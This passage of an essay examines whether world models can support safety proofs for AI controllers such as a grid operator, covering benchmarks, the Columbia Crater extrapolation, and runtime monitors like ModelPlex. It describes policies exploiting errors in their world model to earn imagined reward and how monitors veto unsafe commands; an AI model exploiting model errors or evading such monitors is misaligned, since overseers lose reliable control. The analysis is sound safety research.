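These are good results for a developer who wants to know which of several policies is best. According to Jeon and colleagues, repeating the leaderboard's tests in their model took only 100 hours of computing on a graphics processor. But a safety case needs the failure rate itself, and a model's scores can correlate highly with real ones even when its failure rates are far too low or too high. Models can also err on the unsafe side. The Gemini team's model was pessimistic, but *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found scores slightly higher in its model than on real robots.

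Real trials also give only a rough estimate to compare the model against. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 27% to 73%. A world model's predicted success rate could be wrong by twenty percentage points and still be consistent with the trials.

Even a world model's ranking of policies can depend on how many steps it takes to generate each image. Fewer steps make the model faster, but with only two steps, some of the models in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ranked one policy above another that had done better on the real robot. A developer who validates a world model and then speeds it up should therefore validate it again.

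Learned models are already useful for finding dangers. The Gemini Robotics Team used an image editor to put hazards into simulated scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team then staged these scenes with real objects and saw the same behaviour. An imperfect model can do this well because people can check each danger it finds. A proof of safety also requires that the model miss no danger that matters, and people can't check the ones it misses.

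### Why driving is harder to compare

A robot can attempt a task twenty times with the objects in the same places, but traffic conditions can't be repeated this way for a car on a real road. *DriveE2E* (2025), which presents a driving simulator that reconstructs real junctions, gives this as a reason for not running controlled road tests. Arranging the traffic could endanger other road users. Power grids have the same problem, since nobody can repeat a heatwave or black out a region just to make a comparison.

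*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares a learned model with tests of real vehicles, using six versions of a driving policy and two kinds of dangerous behaviour. The correlation between the model's results and the road tests was −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for braking too late, presumably negative because one scale counts mistakes and the other measures good driving. The six versions ranked in the same order in the model as on the road. These behaviours are closer to a safety question than a task such as picking up a banana. But with only six versions, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.24 to −0.99 by the standard approximation.

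*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a narrower test of whether a driving policy makes the same plan when it sees a generated image in place of the real one. The policy's decisions to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of images, and its planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres. In that simulation the policy makes a new plan about every half second, or nearly 7,000 times an hour, so a 1% disagreement rate would affect almost 70 plans an hour. Most of these disagreements might be harmless, such as braking a moment early, but a regulator can't tell from the percentage alone whether any occur when a child steps into the road.

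### Average accuracy and rare events

A safety proof is mostly about rare events, which have little effect on a model's average accuracy. The cascade that blacked out Spain and Portugal took about twenty seconds. A model that got those twenty seconds wrong but predicted the rest of that year correctly would have been 99.99994% accurate.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven learned world models of robots predict failure, mainly by comparing them with conventional simulators, which allow exact repeats. In the main tests, the best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with the simulator's, but its correlation for the stage of the task at which policies failed was only 0.052. Chance does not explain the difference, because two sets of runs in the simulator had correlations of 0.942 and 0.903 with each other on these two measures.

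They also looked for cliffs, small changes in a scene that make a policy much less reliable. They chose 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured the rates again with new random numbers to avoid relying on lucky runs. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world models understated the change. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

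A world model that smooths out abrupt changes is about the worst kind for a safety proof, because the proof depends on where safe operation ends. On a power grid, voltage can rise gradually until the first generators disconnect, which pushes it higher and causes more to disconnect. A model that represented this as a gradual rise throughout could match years of ordinary data and still fail to predict the collapse.

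The training data may be one cause. *GroundedDream* (2026) notes that a model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can stay too optimistic when a policy departs from them, and two of the models it tested overestimated weaker policies in particular. Grid recordings have a similar bias because operators keep the grid away from collapse nearly all the time.

The broader literature has the same gap. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 163 works published up to September 2026 and concluded that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. A model's stated confidence can also be right on average but far too high for rare hazards. Many of the studies found a fault in a model's predictions or in the plans based on them, but fewer traced how the fault affected what the system did. None of the tests it examined covered the whole chain from the model's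 internal state to physical harm and recovery.

They recommend a test that would suit the grid AI well. Engineers would take one starting situation and a fixed set of possible actions, and evaluate every action in both the world model and an independent reference. They would count two kinds of error separately, because a single dangerous action that the model classifies as safe could lead to a blackout, while too many safe actions classified as dangerous would make the AI overcautious. Finding a reference that does not share the model's mistakes is difficult.

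*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a July brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), finds that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. Some benchmarks measure how good a generated video looks. Newer ones test whether the video obeys basic physics, but a model can score well on these despite poor physical reasoning. The brief recommends that existing safety regimes keep requiring rigorous field tests until better methods exist. Fei-Fei Li, a co-author, heads World Labs, a company that makes world models, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the negative verdict.

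The lack of general benchmarks matters less for the grid, because the regulator would need recordings from the region being modeled anyway. Credibility always concerns a particular use, and even an excellent general benchmark could not show that a model predicts overvoltage in one region. The lack of benchmarks would matter more if the regulator had to choose among general-purpose models without such recordings.

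### Whether anyone can validate a model of an open system

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that "validation" is the wrong name for comparing a model with the world, because nobody can establish that a model of a natural system is true. They were concerned partly about models that predict how radioactive material might spread from a waste site.

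They argue that it is a logical fallacy, affirming the consequent, to conclude that a model is right because its predictions match the measurements. A wrong model's predictions can also match. Natural systems are also open, meaning they depend on conditions that the model leaves out or that nobody has fully measured. And different models can fit the same data, because errors in one part of a model can cancel errors in another.

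Errors that cancel out in a model of a power grid could be dangerous. Suppose the long, lightly loaded lines raise the voltage by 20 kilovolts at night and the generators lower it by 15. A model that puts these effects at 15 and 10 predicts the correct net rise of 5, and it will match every recording made while the generators were running. If the AI switches those generators off to save fuel, the voltage will rise by 20 kilovolts, but the model will predict a rise of 15.

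Oreskes and her co-authors thought that agreement with observations confirms a model to some degree, and that agreement with more varied observations confirms it further, but that the confirmation is never complete. They considered models most useful for exploring and challenging ideas about a system.

The usual reply is that a regulator needs a model that is adequate for its purpose, not a true one. In *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that people should test models for this kind of adequacy. A map of the London Underground, for example, distorts distances but is still adequate for changing trains. Likewise, the FDA had to decide whether the diabetes simulator could replace animals at one stage of testing, not whether it was a true account of human metabolism. The comparisons with patients were relevant to that decision.

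The reply is convincing, and V&V 40 and the FDA's guidance already work this way. But it helps a developer less when the purpose is more demanding. Ranking two controllers requires much less of a model than proving that one of them causes a blackout less than once in a million years. For the proof, the grid model must include any behaviour that could cause blackouts more often than that, though it need not be accurate in every detail. Years of good agreement under human operators are only partial evidence that the model meets this requirement, while one large disturbance that it gets badly wrong can be enough to reject it. The regulator should therefore pick some of the worst disturbances itself to test the model, using recordings the developer has never seen.

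## Evidence that the tests cover the situations that matter

Suppose the grid model has passed every test, including the worst disturbances the regulator could find, but human operators were in charge during every test. The regulator still has to judge applicability, which means whether the tests are relevant to a grid with an AI in charge. Even if a model agrees with every measurement, there may be no evidence that it is accurate in the conditions where people rely on it.

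### From the tests to the real use

Engineers check models of how metal implants heat up in an MRI scanner on a test bench, for example with the implant in a tank of salt water, but the prediction that matters is about a living patient. Pathmanathan, Gray and colleagues (2017), in *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models*, found no well-established method for judging whether such evidence carries over, so they developed one. It breaks the broad question into smaller ones:

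1. Describe the real situation in the tests and the real situation of use, and list the differences.
2. Describe the version of the model used in each, and list which parts stayed the same and which changed.
3. For each part that stayed the same, ask whether any difference between the two real situations could make it wrong.
4. For each part that changed, explain why the new version is credible.
5. If the output of interest is not the one that engineers measured in the tests, explain why success with one supports the other.
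6. Judge the evidence as a whole.

Suppose the grid developer has validated the model on forty recorded line trips and wants to use it for summer nights with the AI in charge. Three parts of the model stay the same. The third step then produces a small table:

| Difference from the recordings | Equations for the lines | Generators' response to high voltage | Customers' demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI changes its orders every second, not every few minutes | Still valid | Doubtful: nobody has recorded it under such rapid orders | Doubtful if the AI also controls car chargers |
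| Nights are hotter | Still valid with a temperature correction | Still valid within the manufacturer's tested range | Doubtful: more air conditioning |
| The grid has twice as many batteries | Still valid | Doubtful: the batteries' electronics may interact with the generators' controls | Still valid |

A bench test of one generator under rapid orders might resolve the first of the four doubts, but forty more line trips of the same kind would not resolve any of them. The main benefit of the method is that it tells the developer which evidence to collect next. It has the same weakness as the ranking of phenomena for reactors, which is that nobody will examine a difference missing from the list. Pathmanathan and his co-authors also accept that the overall judgement is subjective.

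A learned world model that predicts well under one kind of change may predict poorly under another. Zhang and colleagues' WorldFailBench tested whether seven robot world models could identify which of two similar scenes would be harder for a policy. Ctrl-World was right 76% of the time when the scenes differed in an object's size, but 36% of the time when they differed in its orientation. GE-Sim was right 42% of the time for size and 59% for orientation. A developer who compared these two models only on changes in size would have chosen the wrong one for a task in which objects' orientation varies.

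### Columbia and the Crater model

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which led NASA to write its standard for models, also involved a model used in a situation its tests clearly didn't cover. Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 81 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit its left wing. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

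The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report that August described how engineers assessed the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. Over a weekend, Boeing analysts estimated the foam's size and speed from film of the launch, and their estimates later proved very accurate. They then used Crater, an equation that predicts how deep debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-shield tiles.

Engineers had calibrated Crater on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, fired at single tiles. They had not tested anything larger because they did not believe that larger debris could ever hit the shuttle. The analysis put the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the largest test. Yet most of the inputs looked normal:

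| Input to Crater | Validated range | Foam that hit Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |

For debris of a given shape, density and speed, Crater's predicted depth is proportional to the debris's diameter. At three times the validated diameter limit, it predicts three times the depth it predicts at the limit, whether or not real tiles behave that way.

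Crater predicted that the foam would go deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction. They regarded Crater as conservative because it had predicted more damage than occurred in tests with small debris, and it did not account for a dense, strong layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam had not penetrated the shuttle's skin. But the tests had shown overprediction only for small debris, and the board concluded that nobody knew how precise Crater was outside its validated limits.

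The team reasoned much the same way about the wing's leading edge, which is made of carbon panels, not tiles. They had a similar equation for the panels, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with pieces of ice about the size of a thumb. It predicted that debris would go through a panel at angles above 15 degrees, and one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting at 21 degrees. They judged that the foam would not penetrate at that angle because foam is less dense than ice, although the foam was also about 500 times larger than the pieces of ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but nobody did another analysis of the panels.

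On 7 July 2003, investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a leading-edge panel. The foam punched a hole about 40 centimetres across, Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. A member of the board said the test had established the direct cause of the accident.

Crater predicted damage to the tiles, but the wing failed at the leading edge, so trusting that prediction would not have located the hole. Trusting it might have strengthened the case for photographing the wing in orbit, which NASA's managers declined to request. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for this foam. The team never fully explained its assumptions and uncertainty to the managers. At a meeting on 21 January, before the analysis was complete, the managers' chair said, recalling an earlier flight, that foam of that density would not do any damage, according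 to a transcript that Spaceflight Now reprinted.

A grid developer could make the same mistake by assuming that, because the model overstated the voltage peak in forty small faults, it has a safety margin for a large one. A large fault may set off disconnections that no small fault would have revealed. A regulator should therefore count a model's overestimate of danger as a safety margin only in the conditions where someone has measured it.

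### States nobody has observed

A proof extrapolates to every state the model allows, not just to a single case like the piece of foam that Crater's users assessed. A grid with 200 lines, each either in or out of service, has $2^{200}$ possible combinations, or about $10^{60}$. Thirty years of recordings, one per second, contain fewer than a billion moments. The verifier covers all the combinations, but the certificate doesn't show whether the model's predictions for a given state rest on thousands of measurements or on none.

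Some of these states are more doubtful than others. The equations for a transmission line have worked on grids around the world, so an engineer can trust them for a combination of outages that has never occurred. The engineer has much less reason to trust a neural network's predictions there, or anyone's guess about how customers behave after two days without power. The regulator could ask the developer to repeat the proof, assuming that anything might happen in every poorly supported state. If the proof still succeeds, it does not depend on the model's predictions for those states. If it fails, the developer knows which states need evidence.

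Sometimes a model cannot represent the real situation. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person. No amount of testing in ordinary traffic would have shown what the car would do with someone underneath it.

### Why an optimiser finds the model's errors

A developer usually builds a controller by searching for one that does well in the world model. This makes the model's errors more dangerous, because the search favours controllers whose performance the model overestimates.

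Suppose an engineer uses a model to compare a thousand equally good controllers, and the model's predictions of peak voltage have random, independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 kilovolts. If the engineer picks the controller with the lowest predicted peak, its true peak will be, on average, about 6.5 kilovolts higher than predicted, even though the average error over all thousand is zero. An error of that size would use up most of the 8-kilovolt margin in the earlier example between the proven maximum and the voltage at which generators disconnected.

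*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. It proves that almost every imperfect model is exploitable if developers can adjust a policy continuously, as they can with a neural network. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases in which all policies score the same, either in the model or in reality. The result still holds if developers consider only policies close to the best. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and it doesn't show that a developer's search will end on a misranked policy.

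Some reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also limits their size. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any event in the next step, and let $H$ be roughly the number of steps ahead that the AI takes into account. The AI earns between 0 and 1 per step, so it can earn at most $H$ in total. The size of a reversal is the smaller of two margins: the one by which the model prefers the worse policy and the one by which reality prefers the better policy. Rearranging the paper's formula, the largest possible reversal, as a share of $H$, is

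$$\frac{\delta (H-1)}{1+\delta (H-1)}$$

With $\delta = 0.001$, this is 0.9% when the AI looks ten steps ahead and 50% when it looks a thousand steps ahead, which is less than 17 minutes if each step lasts one second. This is a worst case. Most models will do better, but a regulator who knows only that the model is accurate to 0.1% per step can't assume that this one does.

Experiments with robots suggest that the problem is real. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a world model on recordings of a four-legged robot and then trained walking policies inside it. The model made its predictions with a group of five networks, and the team treated disagreement among them as a sign that the model was unsure. They subtracted a penalty from the policy's reward:

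$$\tilde r = r - \lambda u$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, $u$ is the disagreement and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model, but outside it the robot had collisions or could not walk at all. With $\lambda$ at 2 or above, it often just stood still. A value of 1 worked well. Since the team changed only the penalty, this is good evidence that the weakly penalised policies had exploited errors in the model. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced the set-up and found the same trade-off. A stronger penalty lowered the imagined reward but brought it closer to the reward in a simulator.

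*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) measured how much repairing a world model improves the policy trained in it. Researchers trained one policy in the original model and another in the repaired version, then gave each 200 trials on a real robot. The operator did not know which policy was running. The success rate was 46.0% with the original model and 76.5% with the repaired one. In the hardest scene, a two-step task, it rose from 14% to 62%.

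*GroundedDream* reports a smaller effect on four real tasks. Training in a world model corrected with real data raised success by 20 percentage points over the starting policy. That was 12 points more than training in the uncorrected model, so the uncorrected model still improved the policy by about 8 points. Neither experiment distinguishes a policy exploiting the model's errors from one simply learning less because the model is less accurate.

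Many learned models also overestimate success. In one test from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot should have failed to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a convincing video of it succeeding. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the best-fit line through the ordinary world models' results assigned a success rate of about 9% to a policy that always fails. Optimising a policy in such a model puts less pressure on it to avoid failure. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy trained this way can keep the model's biases even if it no longer uses the model after deployment.

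*Dream-MPC* (2026), by contrast, found little difference between predicted and actual rewards when a controller learned to swing a jointed pendulum upright. It says this was probably because the controller looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. A grid AI could also replan every second, which would correct many small errors. Replanning would help less when an action taken now, such as switching off a generator that needs hours to restart, causes trouble later.

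### What the remedies cost

Bhamidipaty and his co-authors describe two usual remedies, both of which make the policy more cautious. One penalises uncertainty, as Li and colleagues did, and the other keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data.

A penalty works only if the model's uncertainty is high where its predictions are wrong. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate estimates of uncertainty often make policies worse. Five networks trained on the same recordings can make similar predictions that are all wrong, particularly about something missing from the recordings. The right penalty strength is also hard to choose, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that each task may need its own setting. They could see which policies walked, but a grid developer cannot try several settings to see which ones cause blackouts.

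If the AI stays close to what human operators have done, it is much easier to argue that the old recordings apply, because the conditions are similar. But this also removes much of the reason to use an AI. A sensible compromise would be to let the AI depart from past practice in small steps, collecting new measurements after each step before taking the next.

Another approach is to repair the model by training it on failures. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of failed attempts by a physical robot arm. After further training on successful demonstrations alone, 90% of these predictions looked like successes. The share fell to 33% when the training included altered attempts that the team had confirmed as failures, which is still far too many for a proof of safety. Confirmed failures are also hard to obtain for a grid, although a test bench could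 supply failures of single machines.

Bhamidipaty and his co-authors instead proposed asking people which of two sequences generated by the model looks more realistic, concentrating on cases where the model is unsure. In a test on small mazes, 1,600 such labels raised the model's accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%, but the labels came from a program that knew the true maze, not from people. People could hardly tell that a simulated voltage is 3% too low, though they can easily see that a character should not walk through a wall.

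Even with these remedies, the model has to be validated again after the developer chooses the controller. Tests done before the search cover the states that human operators visited. The regulator needs tests in the states that this controller tends to steer the system into, because that is where the search is most likely to have exploited an error in the model.

### When deployment changes the grid

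A model that is accurate when it is approved can become wrong because people respond to the AI. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that rules based on a model of the economy can fail when people adapt to the rules.

On a power grid, prices could cause this. Suppose the AI makes electricity cheap between 2 and 4 a.m., when the model predicts little demand. Companies that sell car chargers then program them to run during those hours. If 100,000 cars draw 7 kilowatts each, demand drops by 700 megawatts within seconds at 4 a.m., and the voltage jumps. The recordings contain nothing like this, because nobody had a reason to program the chargers that way before the AI was in use.

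A learned model can also mislead an AI when nobody adapts. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Jie Zou (2026) distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from predicting what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. Suppose human operators always start reserve generators before a storm. Blackouts are then more common when the reserves are running, and a model that learned only this correlation might predict that switching them off makes the grid safer.

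The developer can include anticipated reactions among the model's possibilities. For unanticipated ones, it would help to introduce the AI gradually and validate the model again at each stage. But if the AI runs only 1% of the region, charger companies have little reason to respond to it, and they may change their behaviour only once it runs the whole region.

### Recognising the edge of an operating domain

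A developer can respond by declaring an operating domain, such as temperatures from −10 to 35°C, demand between 2,000 and 6,000 megawatts and at most two lines out of service. The AI gives up control outside this domain. The proof then needs a credible model only inside the domain, and the regulator can check how well the recordings cover it. This is an improvement, but the developer must also show that the system will detect when it is leaving the domain.

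The domain has to include every condition that affects the model's accuracy. Crater's users could have found density, speed and shape all within limits and still missed another condition that mattered. The domain also has to account for combinations of conditions. The recordings may include hot nights, low demand and double outages but never all three at once, and a list of separate ranges would count that combination as covered. Finally, the system must be able to measure each condition because, as Zou says of driverless cars, a system validated under certain assumptions has to keep determining whether they still hold.

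Some departures will not show up in any listed condition, so researchers have tried to detect them from the model's uncertainty. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car whose world model was trained without examples of the car entering one of two danger zones. When the model simulated the car entering that zone, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A check on the predicted state alone would have missed this error, because the safe place was familiar from training. They therefore measure how much several networks disagree about the step from one state to the next, and raise an alarm when the disagreement $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. In simulation and on a real robot arm, their system reliably steered away from failures.

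The guarantee behind the alarm is weaker than it may seem. Seo and colleagues set the threshold with recordings that they had kept out of the training, so that, for a chosen $\alpha$,

$$P(u < \epsilon \mid \text{familiar}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This limits false alarms, but a safety case also needs a limit on missed alarms, which means a lower bound on $P(u \ge \epsilon \mid \text{unfamiliar})$. The method can't provide this bound because it has no examples of unfamiliar situations to calibrate on.

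Even rare missed alarms matter when the promised risk is small. Suppose the grid leaves its domain ten times a year, the system misses 1% of these exits, and 1% of the missed exits end in a blackout. That would cause one blackout per thousand years, a thousand times the rate the developer has promised. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 1% of exits, the developer would need about 300 test exits without a miss. If nothing else changed, reaching one blackout in a million years would require a miss rate of one in 100,000, and showing that rate with the same confidence would take about 300,000 test exits without a miss. The test exits would also have to resemble the ones that will occur in operation.

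The alarm must also come early enough to act on. The disconnections that blacked out Spain and Portugal took about twenty seconds, and an operator who has not run the grid in months can hardly take over in that time. The edge of the domain must therefore lie well inside the region where the model is credible, and a safe fallback, such as a simple controller, must be ready to take over.

Past records may also understate how often the grid will reach the edge of the domain. Human operators keep away from limits, but an AI rewarded for cheap electricity will run close to them if power is cheapest there, and an ordinary fault can then push the grid outside the domain. The developer should therefore use trials with the AI in charge to estimate how often the grid will leave the domain, and the regulator should reject an estimate based only on how often it did so under human operators.

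## Cautious models and run-time monitoring

A safety proof can apply to a real power grid even if the model it relies on is inexact. The proof still applies if the model allows for everything the real grid can do, even if it also allows for many things the grid will never do. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. This gives proponents of guaranteed safe AI a good reply to the objection that no grid model will ever be exact. The regulator has to believe only that the grid stays within the range of behavior the model allows, which is a much weaker claim than that the model's predictions are right.

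### A range in place of a prediction

Suppose the voltage on a region's lines should be 400 kilovolts, and generators disconnect at 440. Every second the grid AI removes half of any excess voltage, while faults and changes in demand add some more. If $e$ is the excess in kilovolts and $w$ is the amount added, the excess one second later is

$$e^+ = \frac{e}{2} + w$$

A developer with a point prediction might assume that $w$ is 10 during a certain kind of fault. The first time $w$ is 11 instead, the model is false and the proof no longer applies. A more cautious developer assumes only that $w$ is never more than 15. If the excess is at most 30 now, then a second later it is at most $30/2 + 15 = 30$, and the same reasoning covers every later second. A grid that starts at or below 430 kilovolts therefore stays at or below that level, and the generators stay connected. The proof holds for any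 $w$ up to 15, whether it is random or a saboteur chooses it.

A model handles Knightian uncertainty through what computer scientists call nondeterminism. A developer who has rough odds can use a set of probability distributions instead. Suppose the records suggest that each storm has a 1% to 3% chance of cutting an important line. The model then includes every value in that range, and the verifier has to assume the worst one. In a year with ten storms, the chance of losing the line is at most 30%, whichever value is right.

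Dalrymple and colleagues state the general condition for a sound abstraction. Let $f$ be the way the real system changes from one moment to the next, $g$ the way the model changes, and $a$ the relation that links each real state to the model states that describe it. Reading from left to right, the condition is

$$f \circ a \preceq a \circ g$$

In the voltage example, a real state includes thousands of currents and switch positions, but the model's description of it keeps only the voltage. On the left, the real grid takes a step and we then describe the result in the model's terms. On the right, we describe the grid first and the model takes the step. Every result possible on the left must also be possible on the right. If this condition holds for every single step, it also holds for any number of steps.

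*Power System CBFs*, a 2026 work on certifying power-system controllers, describes its safety certificate as "sound and one-sided". If the computed range of behaviour avoids the unsafe region, the system described by the equations is safe. If the range touches that region, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may consist of behaviour that never happens.

### Testing whether the range is wide enough

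The limit of 15 kilovolts is a claim about the world, and it may be false. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states that safety results carry over from a model to a real system only if the model's reachable set, the outputs that are possible at each moment, contains the real system's reachable set. Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real grid, so engineers check that each measurement falls within the model's reachable set, which is called conformance testing.

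Suppose the grid's engineers work out $w$ for 1,000 recorded faults and find that it is at most 15 in 996 of them and 16, 17, 18 and 22 in the other four. The model would look excellent by any average, but it is not sound, and any one of those four faults would be enough to show that. Even if $w$ had been at most 15 in all 1,000, that would not have proved the model sound, because the next fault might be worse than any on record.

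Engineers can also let the data set the range. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, start with an ordinary model and calculate how much uncertainty they must add for it to cover every measurement, while keeping its reachable sets as small as possible. They do this for three kinds of conformance:

- **Reachset conformance** compares the outputs at each moment separately.
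- **Trace conformance** requires that the model can reproduce each recorded sequence of outputs as a whole.
- **Simulation conformance** also requires the model to match the system's internal states, so engineers have to measure those too.

Whether a developer needs reachset or trace conformance depends on the specification. Suppose a model allows high voltage in either of two consecutive seconds, but not in both. A real grid with high voltage in both seconds would still pass the moment-by-moment comparison used for reachset conformance, because the model allows high voltage in each second. But a proof that high voltage never lasts two seconds would be wrong about that grid. Reachset conformance is enough for "the voltage never reaches 440", but a rule about how long something lasts generally needs trace conformance.

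Models with ranges also help when credible parts combine into a doubtful whole. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* that reachset conformance still holds when engineers connect parts in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. They demonstrated the method on a test bench for car brakes. In the earlier example of a disturbance swinging between two regions, each regional model understated the response by 2%, and together they wrongly predicted a stable grid. If each model had included a 2% error in its range, the combined range would have included growing swings, and the verifier would correctly have failed to prove stability.

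The statistical guarantees for the parts also carry over to the whole, but they get weaker. If a model has a hundred parts and each has a 1% chance of leaving its range, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 100%. To guarantee a lower figure, the developer would need to know more about how the failures are related.

### Statistical limits on the next error

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. If the next fault comes from the same mix as the 1,000 recorded ones, each of the 1,001 is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the new fault exceeds all the others is at most 1 in 1,001. The developer can therefore say that, with a probability of about 99.9%, the next fault will add no more than 22 kilovolts. This needs no assumption about how fault sizes are distributed, and it works even if the underlying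 model is poor. Lützow and colleagues derive limits for unseen behaviour, also without assuming a distribution. In their experiments, which included data from an industrial robot, their models covered unseen behaviour more reliably than the alternatives they tried, including a conformal method.

The assumption that the next fault comes from the same mix as the recorded faults is called exchangeability. It is doubtful for the grid AI because all the recordings come from a grid under human control.

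Even if the assumption holds, the 99.9% is an average over all faults. If one fault in 500 comes from a severe storm, the limit could be too low for half of those faults without contradicting the figure. The limit also applies to one fault at a time. In a region with 1,000 faults a year, about one fault a year would exceed it on average, which is far too often to support a claim that the blackout risk is one in a million.

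For learned models, researchers try to measure the abstraction error, which is the difference between an event's probability in the model and in the real environment. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* finds that current estimates are conservative and often assume that the data distribution is fixed or that the agent has explored every state. In its example, a delivery robot that has learned mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there, so an error measured in the corridor is not evidence about the shortcut. The paper proposes updating the estimate continually as the robot moves, and treating the shortcut as uncertified until the estimate has been updated.

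### What caution costs

Wider limits make a model easier to believe and a proof harder to find. In the voltage example, the highest voltage the developer can rule out exceeding is $400 + 2w_{\max}$, where $w_{\max}$ is the limit on $w$:

| Limit on $w$ (kV) | Recorded faults above the limit | Highest possible voltage in the model (kV) | Proof that generators stay connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 430 | Yes |
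| 19 | 1 | 438 | Yes |
| 22 | 0 | 444 | No |
| 25 | 0 | 450 | No |

Only the last two models agree with all the recordings, and neither supports a proof. The most cautious model allows anything to happen, so it is certainly sound, but it cannot be used to prove anything.

Sometimes a developer can restore the proof by improving the controller instead of the model. If the AI removed two thirds of the excess every second instead of half, a limit of 22 would keep the voltage at or below 433 kilovolts. Removing the excess faster might need more equipment or waste more energy, as with reactors that run below full power because of pessimistic assumptions. More measurements can also narrow the range if it is wide only because data are lacking, but not if the grid really varies that much.

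A developer whose proof fails will be tempted to narrow the range, so the regulator should ask for the measurements behind every limit. Crater's users lacked such measurements for large debris.

### How ModelPlex derives a monitor

If a proof depends on the grid staying within certain limits, it helps to check this during operation. A monitor for ordinary software can stop the program after something goes wrong, but a monitor on a physical system has to act earlier because "there is no way of reverting time" (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*).

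The difficulty is knowing what to check. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method that derives the conditions from the verified model, together with a proof that they are the right ones. They explain it with a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds up to $m$ litres and now contains $x$. A controller chooses a flow $f$ of between −1 and 1 litre per second, and chooses again within $\varepsilon$ seconds. The tank cannot overflow before the next choice if $f$ is at most $(m-x)/\varepsilon$, and a theorem prover can show that a controller obeying this rule is safe forever. If $x^+$ is the new level after $t$ seconds, the main conditions to check are

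$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + ft, \qquad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, contains 9.6, and has a controller that chooses every second. The flow can then be at most 0.4. If the controller chooses 0.3, the level a second later should be 9.9. If the sensor shows 9.97, the tank has not overflowed, but water is coming from somewhere that the model leaves out. (A practical monitor would allow some slack for small effects such as disturbances in the pipes.)

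ModelPlex produces three monitors. The controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect and replaces an unsafe one. The model monitor checks whether the latest measurements fit the model. The prediction monitor checks whether the next state could become unsafe if the real system departs from the model by up to a stated amount. When a check fails, a fallback controller takes over that has been proved safe and is usually simpler.

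This arrangement can make an AI safer without anyone verifying the AI, because the monitor checks only its commands. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes several ways to combine monitoring with machine learning. If developers add the monitor only after training, the AI may perform worse because its training included no vetoes. If they train it with the monitor in place, it learns faster which actions are unsafe, but may come to depend on the monitor's corrections. When several models are plausible, the system can restrict the AI to actions that are safe in all of them and discard any model whose predictions fail. This works as long as at least one of the models is right.

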